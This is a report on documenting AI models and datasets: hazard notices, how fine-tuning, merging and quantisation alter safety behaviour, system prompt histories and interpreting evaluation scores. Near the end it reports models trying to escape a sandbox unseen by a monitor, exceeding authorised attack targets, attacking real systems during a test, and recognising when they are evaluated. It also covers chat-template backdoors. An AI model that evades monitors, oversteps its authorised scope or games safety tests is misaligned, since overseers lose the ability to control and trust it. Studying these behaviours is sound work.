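The report would replace the dataset at a permanent identifier, so that old references lead to the explanation instead of an error page. A central public list would collect these reports. In the paper's invented example, the lab has kept the email address of everyone who downloaded its dataset and writes to them all, which isn't possible when downloads are anonymous.

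This was still not normal practice when *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) again found no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 repositories Peng and colleagues had identified. But it relied on a simple Google search, so the drop may not be real.

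The developers of LAION-5B, a list of five billion captioned images on the web, handled their withdrawal better in that they eventually gave existing users a replacement. They took the list down in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material among the images, and published a cleaned version in August 2024, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). The new version did not affect the copies users already had.

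In a more recent case, warnings were attached to papers while the data they used stayed available. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes 124 papers on medical prediction models built from two datasets of unknown origin, both hosted on Kaggle, a data-sharing site owned by Google. The journal *Scientific Reports* has retracted three of the papers, but Kaggle said the datasets didn't violate its terms. One researcher had defended using the data by citing 25 other articles that used it. A retraction notice on one of those articles doesn't warn people who find the dataset itself.

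A label attached to the copy itself might help a great deal. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) gave five language models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of European Union law and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When each passage was dated and labeled as original or corrected, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The labels made the task very easy, and Gracia's company develops related tools. The result is still encouraging for hazard notes that AI agents will read, provided the agents receive the label.

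### Notices to known customers

Companies that run a model on their own computers have a big advantage over publishers of downloadable models because they know who their customers are. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines what happens when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announce that they will shut down a model. Kim matched public code changes on GitHub to the official dates and estimated that developers made 82% of the changes away from retired models after the shutdown. Several learned of the shutdown only when their software started returning errors.

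Two people who read a sample of the late changes classed 40% as repairs and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, so the 82% figure doesn't mean that 82% of the applications broke. Some developers had probably stopped using the model earlier and were only removing old references to it.

Longer notice seemed to help, though not consistently. The share of late changes was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 97% for one OpenAI model with six months' notice, and 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. Developers leaving the Assistants API had to rewrite code rather than just change a model name, which may have led them to plan ahead.

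A shutdown eventually forces developers to act, but a model keeps working after a hazard notice, and routine maintenance is unlikely to remove it. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 GitHub projects that use downloadable models. Between consecutive releases, the projects changed their models in only 406 of 2,814 cases, about a third as often as they changed their software libraries, and they tended to add models rather than replace them.

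### What software advisories have that models lack

A security flaw found in a software library usually gets a permanent public identifier, such as a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. An advisory then names the library and the affected versions, for example everything from 2.0 up to the fix in 2.4. Tools such as npm audit and GitHub's Dependabot compare these advisories with the list of libraries a project uses and alert its maintainers to any matches, so they don't have to remember to check a web page for new warnings.

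Nguyen and colleagues conclude that equivalent mechanisms for AI models either don't exist or are immature. Hugging Face gives every model a name and every revision a code, so a company can say exactly which weights are faulty. But there is no machine-readable advisory for the fault itself that other sites and tools could look up, and loading a flagged model doesn't trigger a warning.

Version ranges are a deeper problem because they depend on one project releasing its versions in order. The hospital group's model has its own name and no place in the company's numbering. Even if the hospital group declared which model it had fine-tuned, the company couldn't tell from the version number whether fine-tuning had removed the fault.

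Software suppliers have a partial answer to this in VEX, a format for declaring whether a flaw in a component affects their own product. One permitted answer is that they are still investigating. Nguyen and colleagues suggest similar records for models, alongside the bills of materials that list what a system contains. For the dosage fault, such a record might read (again, the details are invented):

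> Hazard DM-1 (unsafe doses in Portuguese) affects versions 2.0 and 2.1 of the dosage model and is fixed in 2.2. Quantised copies of 2.0 and 2.1 should be assumed affected. It is unknown whether a fine-tuned version is affected until someone runs the attached test on it. The hospital group's version is affected, and gave 15 unsafe answers out of 50 even with line 4 in place.

The record still has to reach people. Nguyen and colleagues want a warning or an approval step to appear when software requests a flagged model. Many programming frameworks download models through the same few Hugging Face functions, so changing those functions would cover a lot of software. Kim proposes automatically checking the model names in a project's code against providers' lists of retired models. The same check could work for hazards, since 94% of the code changes in Kim's study involved a model name written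 directly into the code.

Neither proposal would help the developer in Lisbon, whose app loads a renamed file from its own disk. The app could compare the file's checksum with a public list of hazards each time it starts, but the list would need to include that quantised file, because quantising a model changes its checksum. So whoever made the file would have to report it, or someone would have to trace it back to the original model.

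Somebody also has to accept reports and maintain the list. Luccioni and colleagues would give this job to a major conference or professional body and let anyone report a problem with a dataset. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes letting government agencies, industry groups and public-interest groups withdraw a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, if its developers have abandoned it. It also recommends extra transparency from these outside bodies, since their motives may differ from the developers'. Abandoned models need the same arrangement, and the extra transparency seems wise for them too, because a competitor could file a damaging report.

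Luccioni and colleagues note that disclosure can itself cause harm, and would therefore let the timing and detail of a report vary. The dosage fault is an easy case, because users need the warning and an attacker gains little from it. If the hazard were a phrase that switches off a model's refusals, a full hazard note would also give attackers that phrase. Software maintainers often prepare a fix before they publish a flaw. The developer of an open-weight model can do the same for its own repository, but the old weights will still be on other people's machines when the flaw becomes public.

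## Tests of whether documented safety behaviour survives changes to a model

The invented advisory for the dosage model marks fine-tuned versions as unknown until someone tests them. Researchers have now tested enough derivatives to show that changes to a model often alter its safety behaviour, and not by a consistent amount. A reader therefore can't judge a derivative by taking the parent's card and making an allowance.

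### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that people can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on general collections of harmless questions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model using two collections with the safety questions removed. After fine-tuning on either collection, both models followed more of the 440 unsafe instructions in the test.

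The harmfulness seems to come mainly from new content in the training answers. When Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers, it ended up far less harmful than when they trained it on answers people had written to the same questions.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on even a small amount of ordinary data sharply weakened refusals in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Two other abilities that the researchers had trained into the models declined much less. Someone who fine-tunes a model and checks only that it still does its job would probably miss the weakened refusals.

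### An audit of public derivatives

In those experiments the researchers chose the training data. Han and Takahashi tested models that other people had published, picking them from the derivatives in their census of model cards. They compared eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B, with the official releases. They used 15 benchmarks grouped into four axes:

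- safety, with five benchmarks of harmful requests
- cyber, with five on help with cyberattacks
- excessive refusal, with three sets of harmless requests that an overcautious model might turn down
- general ability, with two on knowledge and reasoning

Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better on every axis. The table gives the change in points from the official release, so a negative number under "Safety" means the model complied with harmful requests more often.

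| Model | Safety note on its card | Safety | Acceptance of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama group** | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B, before instruction training | Yes | −17.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis, trained on content-safety data | Yes | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC, for calling functions | No | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct, for programming | No | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP, for assessing cyber threats | Yes | −2.0 | +10.3 |
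| A version with refusals deliberately removed | Yes | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen, for calling functions | Yes | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr, for general instructions | No | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| **Average** | | **−4.9** | **+2.6** |
| **Qwen group** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder, for programming | No | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful, trained on harmful data | No | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard, for checking other models | Yes | +0.5 | −23.0 |
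| Qwen3-1.7B-FC, for using tools | Yes | +18.5 | −29.7 |
| **Average** | | **+0.7** | **−20.1** |

Safety fell by 4.9 points on average in the Llama group, although one model in the group, Vikhr, became safer. The Qwen group had no average drop, but only because one large gain cancelled one large loss.

A fixed discount therefore can't correct an inherited statement. The official Llama model scored 55.8 for safety. A reader who took off 4.9 points would expect 50.9 from any model in the group, but the actual scores ranged from about 38 to 62. For the Qwen group, the average discount would be roughly zero, but the scores ranged from about 51 to 82. A discount also can't account for how some models gained safety. Qwen3-1.7B-FC refused more harmful requests than its parent but also many more harmless ones, so a hospital that chose it for its safety score might find it won't answer ordinary questions.

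Han and Takahashi had the same difficulty when they tried to repair the models. They made one patch for each base model and applied it to all the related models. In the Llama group, the patch raised average safety by 8.5 points, but the overall scores of three of the eight models fell.

The rest of the card doesn't help much in predicting a model's behaviour either. Aegis was trained for safety and has a safety note, but it did worse than every other model in its group except the one with no instruction training. Vikhr, which has no note, did best. A coding model lost 13.5 points in one group and 3.1 in the other. Han and Takahashi conclude that the safety notes are a poor guide to how a model will behave.

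The Llama average needs correcting because it includes Meta's own model from before instruction training, which is a predecessor of the official release, not a fine-tuned version of it. Without that model, the average safety loss is 3.1 points, and the loss on the cyber axis falls from 4.8 points to 0.6.

Two more models, Aegis and code-instruct, may belong with the model from before instruction training. Han and Takahashi measured how far one block of weights in each model differs from the official release. The difference is 18.3% for all three of these models and under 4% for the other five. The makers of Aegis and code-instruct most likely started from the earlier model, in which case these two never had the safety training they appear to have lost. Leaving out all three brings the average loss down to 0.9 points. If this explanation is right, a correct entry for the parent model would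 have been more useful to a reader than any safety note, because it would have shown that the official release's card didn't apply.

The groups are also small, and the researchers chose them for variety, so the averages don't estimate what happens to a typical derivative. Results for the larger models, with four derivatives per base, were no more consistent. Average safety rose by 1.4 points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and fell by 2.3 points for a Qwen model with 27 billion.

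Every model received the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. This kept the comparison fair but may have hidden safety losses that would appear when someone runs a derivative without such a prompt. Three AI models judged the answers and all agreed on only 22.4% of them, so Han and Takahashi advise against relying on the exact number of points. The spread between models is harder to dismiss, but a difference of one or two points could easily be noise.

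### Merging

A merged model combines two or more models, each with its own safety statements, and some of those statements may remain true after the merge while others don't. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested this with two versions of Google's Gemma-3-1B. They trained one to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and it gave the right rating 77% of the time. They trained the other to refuse jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, and it refused 88% of them.

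The researchers then merged the two models with equal weight, using four standard methods. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the jailbreak prompts, but they rated at most 12.9% of the medical prompts correctly, compared with about 25% for random guessing. A model card that combined both parents' claims would have been nearly right about refusals but badly wrong about ratings.

The refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as the rating training, which probably explains why the merged models kept refusing but lost the ability to rate. But when the researchers cut the refusal data to the same size as the rating data, three of the four merging methods still lost the rating ability. The fourth recovered some of it (20% of ratings were correct), but its refusal rate fell to 29%. The researchers tested only one pair of very small models, so other pairs may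 merge better.

Merging a harmless skill into a model can make it comply with more harmful requests or fewer, depending on the base model. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, made 120 merged models from three base models and gave each one 400 harmful requests. Mistral-7B complied with 48% of the requests before merging and more than half after a merge with a version trained on mathematics. The rate fell from 20% to as low as 9% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17% to 7% with Llama-3.1-8B.

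Ma and colleagues found that most of the improvement in the last two results came from the way their graders scored requests for copyrighted text, so putting those results on a model card could mislead readers.

They also found that the choice of merging method hardly mattered. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which used merging to restore safety after fine-tuning, got inconsistent results from TIES, one of the same methods, which in some cases made the model more harmful. So a reader can't tell from the method's name how merging affected a model's safety.

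People also merge instruction-tuned models back towards their pre-tuning versions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. After merging, the models scored worse on a test for toxic text but almost the same on a test of hazardous knowledge. Whoever documents such a merge has to check each safety statement separately.

### Quantisation

Quantisation should be the change that safety behaviour survives most easily, and at 8 bits per weight it usually is. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found no significant change at 8 bits.

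Quantising to 4 bits changed the safety behaviour of two of the three models, in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. In another test, Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to produce harmful text, by about 6 points. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

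Kaya also made copies with random changes to the weights, of the same size as the rounding errors, and the effects of these changes averaged close to zero. The direction of the change therefore depends on the exact errors from a particular conversion, and two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. Copies in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for GGUF files, showed no significant change for either Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B.

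*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found much larger losses among 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality held up or improved, so a developer who checked only text quality would have approved all nine. Seven of the nine came from AWQ and GPTQ, two popular methods of making 4-bit copies. None came from GGUF copies at 5 bits or more.

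One of the nine was an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B, which lost 23 points. Kaya also tested an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B and found no significant change. The two studies used different prompts and software, so they don't contradict each other. But "Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit AWQ" accurately describes both copies and isn't enough to predict how either one behaves.

The choice of model can affect refusals more than quantisation does. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that refusal rates for harmful medical requests ranged from 10% to 75% across five models at full precision. That gap was wider than any change from quantisation, though two of the models lost a substantial part of their refusals at 4 bits.

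Some compression happens only while a model runs. To save memory, software can store the model's intermediate results for the conversation so far (the key-value cache) with less precision. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found little change in refusals at 8 bits. At 2 bits, Gemma-2-9B refused 13% of harmful requests instead of 73%. Llama-3.1-8B refused more at 3 bits than at full precision, but far less at 2 bits. This compression doesn't change the weights or their checksum, so anyone who compared them with the original would conclude that the model card still applied.

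### When someone repeats the training

Suppose the hospital group retrains its model every few months on new records. Its card lists 15 unsafe answers out of 50, measured after one training run. The next run could produce a different count even if the group kept the same data. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning five times and changed only the random seed, which controls things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model followed 73% of unsafe instructions after one run and 82% after another. Part of that difference comes from randomness in the answers.

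In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) studied this variation on a larger scale. They define a recipe as everything that determines the result of training except chance, including the base model, data, settings and software. They ran each of 36 recipes 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. Each run trained a detector to recognise false answers, and counted as a failure if the detector's accuracy, averaged over true and false answers, was below 70%.

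With one recipe, most runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 failed. The average was 88%, but almost none of the runs scored near that, so a card with the average would have misdescribed nearly every model. Giving the score from a single good run would have hidden the failures. Choi and colleagues also read the cards of 300 fine-tuned models. Three included results from more than one run, and none gave the rate at which training failed.

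They propose adding a recipe card to the model card. It would state the minimum acceptable score, who chose it, how many runs the developer made and how many fell short, including any that the developer threw away. It would also give an upper limit on the failure rate. The calculation is simple when no run has failed. If a recipe fails with probability p, the chance that all of N independent runs succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a limit with 90% confidence, set that chance to 0.10 and solve for p:

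> p = 1 − 0.10^(1/N)
>
> 5 runs: p ≈ 37%
>
> 22 runs: p ≈ 9.9%
>
> 59 runs: p ≈ 3.8%

Five successes in a row are therefore compatible with a recipe that fails more than a third of the time. The same arithmetic applies to test questions if they are independent. The original dosage team found no unsafe answers in 50 with line 4 in place, so the true rate could still be as high as 4.5%.

The failure rate on a recipe card doesn't apply to the same procedure on different data. One recipe never failed in 59 runs on question answering, but when Choi and colleagues used its settings to train on dialogue, 20 of 29 runs failed. So the hospital group couldn't rely on another hospital's failure rate and would have to measure its own.

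The experiments measured detectors rather than refusals. Running a training recipe 22 or 59 times also takes a lot of compute when the model is large. The method is useful only to people who retrain the model, since anyone who downloads a finished model can test that exact file.

### What a retest takes from the old record

One could conclude from these results that documenting derivatives is futile and only retesting counts. Kaya recommends testing every 4-bit copy against its original, and Han and Takahashi want organisations to measure safety before any high-risk release. If a derivative's safety score can be more than 13 points below its parent's or more than 18 points above it, as in the Qwen group, a safety statement copied from the parent may do little except give people false confidence. Tests also work on a model that has no card.

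An assurance such as "the model refuses harmful medical requests" should lapse as soon as someone fine-tunes the model, until they have tested it again. A hazard note is useful even when it is no longer true. The hospital group may waste an afternoon looking for a Portuguese fault that has gone, but without the note it probably wouldn't look at all. None of the 15 benchmarks in the audit covers medicine doses in Portuguese, so the group could get excellent scores on all of them and still release a dangerous model.

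The tester also has to know how the original team triggered the fault, because a different setting can change the result. When Fraser and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random each answer is, the Llama models became more harmful on average but the Mistral models didn't.

The grading method also affects the results. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight small models. A program that searched for typical refusal phrases found that 4-bit copies refused 4.7 points less often. After calibration against two people's judgements, the rise in harmful compliance was only 2.6 points. An earlier version of the program had missed many refusals from one family of models because they contained curly apostrophes, which the list of phrases lacked. If the hospital group grades more strictly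 than the original team did, some of its 15 unsafe answers may come from the grading rather than the fine-tuning.

Repeating one question from a bug report isn't enough either. In Kaya's study, the grader gave even the 8-bit copies a different verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts in one test, though their overall rates hadn't changed significantly. One changed answer therefore proves very little. The tester needs all 50 questions and the original count, and preferably the original answers, to compare the two models question by question.

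Relying on an old record can also make testing too narrow. The largest average change in the Qwen group was in refusals of harmless requests, which a list of the parent's known hazards might not have included. The hospital group should therefore run some general tests as well. If it can run only one set, it should start with the parent's recorded hazards, because somebody has already seen the model fail there.

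## What a later reader needs to interpret system prompts and evaluation records

An engineer who repeats an old safety test needs the original system prompt and evaluation record as well as the weights. Even if a company keeps the prompt and the score, it can easily lose the information that explains them, such as why someone added a particular line to the prompt or how much earlier text the model could use during the test.

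### Where system prompts are stored

Before each answer, software uses the chat template to combine the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one text. A developer's own system prompt normally replaces any default in the template.

| Where the prompt is | Who gets it | How they can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's server | Users of the provider's own app | The provider edits it, or a developer uses the model through the programming interface, which leaves it out |
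| An app's code | Users of that app | Someone deletes a line, or another team uses the model without copying the code |
| The chat template in a model's repository | People whose software applies the template and who supply no prompt | The app supplies its own prompt, or a merge takes the template of a different parent |
| The metadata of a converted file, such as a GGUF | People who run that file with its own template | Whoever converts the file edits the template, or the software uses a different one |

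*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that anyone can change the template in a GGUF file with ordinary file-editing tools and no retraining. The software that runs the model may also ignore the template. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) reports that Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, can't read the usual template format. When a file has no template in Ollama's format, Ollama picks the closest match from a library its developers wrote. If line 4 of the dosage model's prompt was in the original template, the substitute probably won't contain it.

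Some models have nowhere to put a system prompt. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models with a system prompt telling them to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, but tested Gemma-2-9B without one because its template has no system role. A reader who compared the three models' results without knowing this would attribute any effect of the missing prompt to Gemma itself. A company that moved its dosage assistant to Gemma would have to put line 4 somewhere else, perhaps in the user's first message, and test whether it still worked there.

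Default templates can differ even within one model family. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) used four sizes of the same model and found two templates. With "thinking" switched off, the template for the two larger sizes still inserts an empty thinking section before the answer, while the template for the two smaller sizes doesn't. The researchers kept both templates because they expected an unfamiliar opening to disturb the smaller models more than the difference between templates would. Since "we used the default template" is ambiguous, a record should include the assembled text that the model received.

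### What a default safety prompt does

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) describes how Meta dropped the default safety prompt for Llama 2, which it released in 2023. Meta used the prompt in all the evaluations in its technical report, then made it the default in its official code. After the launch, Meta removed the default to make the model more helpful, accepting some loss of safety, and kept the prompt only in an example.

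The weights had not changed, and the technical report was as accurate as before. But its safety scores came from testing the model with instructions that most users no longer got automatically. A reader would have had to compare the report with the code's change history to notice.

The change mattered because the prompt made the model safer. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) measured how well models' refusals withstood random changes to their weights. Removing the default system prompt weakened safety more than replacing it with a simple role-playing prompt did. Llama 2's prompt also made other companies' models safer. Llama 2 kept some of its safety without the prompt because Meta had also trained it on safe answers that it had produced with a safety prompt in place, so the model had learned some of the behaviour itself. Llama 3 has no default system prompt and still did well on the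 same measure.

The prompt also affects what fine-tuning does. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* found that leaving the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adding it back when using the model preserved more of the model's safety. This contradicts the usual advice to train and test under the same conditions. A model fine-tuned with the prompt may learn to associate its new behavior with that prompt, which would weaken the prompt's effect.

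For the hospital group, this means that "we used the standard system prompt" is ambiguous. The group might have used that prompt during fine-tuning, testing or both, and this choice could have affected its result of 15 unsafe answers out of 50. Its card should therefore include the prompt and template for each stage.

### Why is this line here?

If an app keeps its prompt in its code, a version-control system such as Git records every change with a date, an author and a short commit message. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) used these histories to study 1,262 prompt changes in 243 GitHub projects. Each project had at least 50 stars and ten contributors, so these were not abandoned experiments. Developers mentioned only 21.9% of the changes in their commit messages.

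Some of the messages that mentioned a prompt change didn't explain it, such as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". In a more useful one, the developer wrote that they had modified a prompt so that GPT-3.5 would more reliably return questions in the correct format. The true share of changes with a recorded reason may be higher or lower than 21.9%. The researchers didn't search code comments or discussion pages, where developers sometimes explain changes, and the AI model that picked out the relevant messages may have missed some.

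The missing reasons matter more for prompts than for most code. A programmer can often work out what a line of code does by reading it, but someone reading line 4 would see only ordinary politeness about pharmacists. Tafreshipour and colleagues also found that changes to a prompt can introduce contradictions and often don't change the model's answers as the developer intended.

Since August 2024, Anthropic has published dated system prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps in its release notes. Readers can sometimes guess the reason for a line. Several versions told Claude who had won the November 2024 American presidential election, presumably because its training data ended too early or covered the result poorly. A maintainer could safely delete that line once a newer model knew the answer. Most lines are harder to interpret, and the notes give the wording without the tests or complaints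 that led to it. The prompts don't apply to developers who use Claude through the API.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, started publishing its prompts after things had gone wrong. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 in the morning by someone who had got around its code review. It then put the prompts in a public GitHub repository. That was too late to document the May change, which xAI had already reversed, and its statement didn't quote the instruction.

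The July incident is a better test of a public prompt history. Early that month, xAI added a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI deleted the line. Anyone who read the repository would have concluded that the line caused this behavior.

Four days later xAI said instead that an update to another part of its software had brought back a set of old instructions for 16 hours. Its engineers had experimented with removing instructions and traced the behaviour to three of them, including one that told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering. The line deleted on GitHub was not one of the three. Outsiders couldn't check this account, because the repository contained the published prompt but not everything the software added to it.

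A prompt history therefore shows what changed in one file and when. To learn why, a later maintainer needs a note that somebody wrote at the time. For line 4 it could be very short (the details are invented):

> We added line 4 (refer dose questions to a pharmacist) on 12 May because the model gave unsafe doses in Portuguese (see the dosage test package). Line 4 only works if line 9 keeps answers short. Anyone who wants to change either line should repeat the test first. Line 4 should be deleted when a new model passes the test without it.

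The company can keep the note in the same file as the prompt and have its software remove the note before sending the prompt to the model. A maintainer who opens the file to edit line 4 will then see the note without searching for it.

### What a score needs

A score is harder to interpret than a prompt because so much has gone into one number. To read it later, someone needs:

- the exact version of the model, including any quantisation and the system prompt
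- the version of the tasks, and which of them the testers used
- the test setup, or harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and controls what it can remember
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, number of attempts and how long the model may reason
- the grader, whether a person, a program or another model, with its instructions and the formula for the final score
- the transcripts, which are complete logs of what the model received, wrote and did
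- the effort that went into elicitation, meaning attempts to get the model to show what it can do, for instance with better prompts or extra tools

Elicitation matters most when the result is reassuring. A team that tried one prompt for an afternoon and found no dangerous ability has learned much less than a team that searched for a month and found none, but both would record a score of zero.

The formula can matter as much as the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of new models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In one of them, a model tried to get out of a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, without alerting a monitoring program. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives a success rate of 45% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in the weakest sandbox. But this counts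 only the runs in which the model tried. It refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs:

> 0.45 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.162

The 45% figure is better for judging the monitor, and the 16% figure is better for judging how often this model would escape if asked. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure describes the product customers use.

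Even one sentence can leave out a condition. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond the target it was authorised to attack in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The sentence doesn't specify whether GPT-6 Astra had its safeguards on. If it did, the improvement could come from the safeguards rather than the model.

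### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got two scores, both correct: 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, describes two setups that differ in how they handle the model's memory. In the standard setup, every model has the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

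OpenAI had campaigned for this kind of change since the summer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

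| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the public games only |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

A reader who has only part of this table can badly misjudge how fast the models improved. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day. The opening of OpenAI's announcement gives only the 99.9%, which is 92 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from two months earlier. On the standard setup the jump was 55 points, which is still very large. A results table from ARC Prize puts GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6.2's 100.00% in the same column without naming the setup, though the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explain that a result may come from either setup.

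An evaluation record needs to state how much reasoning the testers allowed, as well as which setup they used. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the amount of reasoning, and it was lower with a little reasoning (17.5%) than with none (35.2%). On the adapted setup, the amount of reasoning made little difference, with all scores between 96.7% and 99.9%.

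The percentages measure how efficiently the model played compared with people, but they are easy to misread as the share of games solved. This is why ARC Prize can truthfully report that humans can solve 100% of the games even though OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones.

The right setup for a safety test depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone worried about a dangerous ability should look at the strongest setup, because an attacker would use it. A company checking its own product should use the product's settings, even if they are poor. Suppose the developer in Lisbon saves memory by deleting the oldest part of each long conversation. Unless the app protects the system prompt, line 4 could be among the first things deleted, and a test made of single questions would not reveal this.

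### When the test turns out to be faulty

Sometimes the record is complete, but people later discover that the test was bad. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a fix, and the project's tests determine whether it works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software developers had removed faulty problems from a larger collection. AI companies quoted scores on it for the next year and a half.

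In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

The faulty problems change how every earlier score should be read. A model that solved 350 of the 500 problems originally scored 70%. Removing the 82 faulty problems leaves 418. If the model had passed all 82, its corrected score would be 268 out of 418, or 64%. If it had failed all 82, its corrected score would be 350 out of 418, or 84%. A reader who has only the original score can't narrow that range, but a list of the problems the model solved would let them calculate the corrected score in minutes.

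Very high scores became more suspicious because a model that scores above 84% must have passed some of the faulty tests. It may have been lucky, or it may have reproduced the original fix from its training data. A reader could look for signs of copying by comparing the model's code with the original fix, if the testers saved its code.

### When the model suspects a test

A safety test is weaker evidence of how a model behaves in real use if the model acts differently because it thinks it is being tested. In 96% of runs of one AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. Such awareness is fairly new in some models. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness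 of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

Old and new scores on the same test may therefore not be comparable, even if the testers changed nothing. For example, AISI and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after it attacked real people's systems during an AISI evaluation. But they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

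Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better, so a later reader cannot assume that good results are slightly too good. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the effect depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

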